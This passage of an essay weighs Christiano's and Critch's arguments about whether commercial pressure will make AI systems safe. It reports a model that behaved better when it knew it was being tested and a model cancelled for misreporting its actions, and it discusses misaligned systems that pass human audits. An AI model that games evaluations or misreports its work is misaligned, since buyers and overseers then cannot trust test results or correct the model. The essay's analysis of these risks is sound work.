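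Christiano had a more basic doubt about commerce. He argued that, for many purposes, people will be reasonably happy with a misaligned system as long as it seems to do a good job, satisfies the board and passes the best audits that humans can understand. Customers would then stop paying for improvements before the system was safe. He also thought that waiting for commercial investment was risky, because AI might advance too fast for companies to solve such problems when they appeared, and a research field is hard to expand quickly. Critch agreed that companies need people working on alignment, but thought an additional researcher would do more good by studying how companies, governments and their AI systems can reach agreements. He said he would reconsider if the largest technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what they wanted.

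Christiano doubts the second of the four premises, and several of the cases support him. Pasco's supervisors counted visits whether or not they were useful, and the Chicago Sun-Times did not check its summer guide until readers complained. If models behave better when they know they are being tested, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in one experiment, published test results could mislead buyers too. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra counts somewhat against him, since OpenAI noticed that the model was misreporting its actions. But testers can reject a model only for faults they find, and Christiano is worried about failures that testing misses.

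The cases also support Critch's view that an AI system can serve its operator well while harming everyone else. Fraud syndicates and the AutoBait group got what they wanted from AI without the kind of race in Critch's story. They would have had no reason to stop even if their competitors had offered to stop too.

That makes his proposed remedy harder to apply. Companies trapped in a race they all dislike can gain from agreeing to slow down, and better ways of negotiating could help them reach an agreement. A fraudster's targets can't offer him anything he would value more than their savings in exchange for leaving them alone. Patients and people who film arrests have somewhat more bargaining power because they can vote, sue or complain to a regulator, but they depend on the law for that power.
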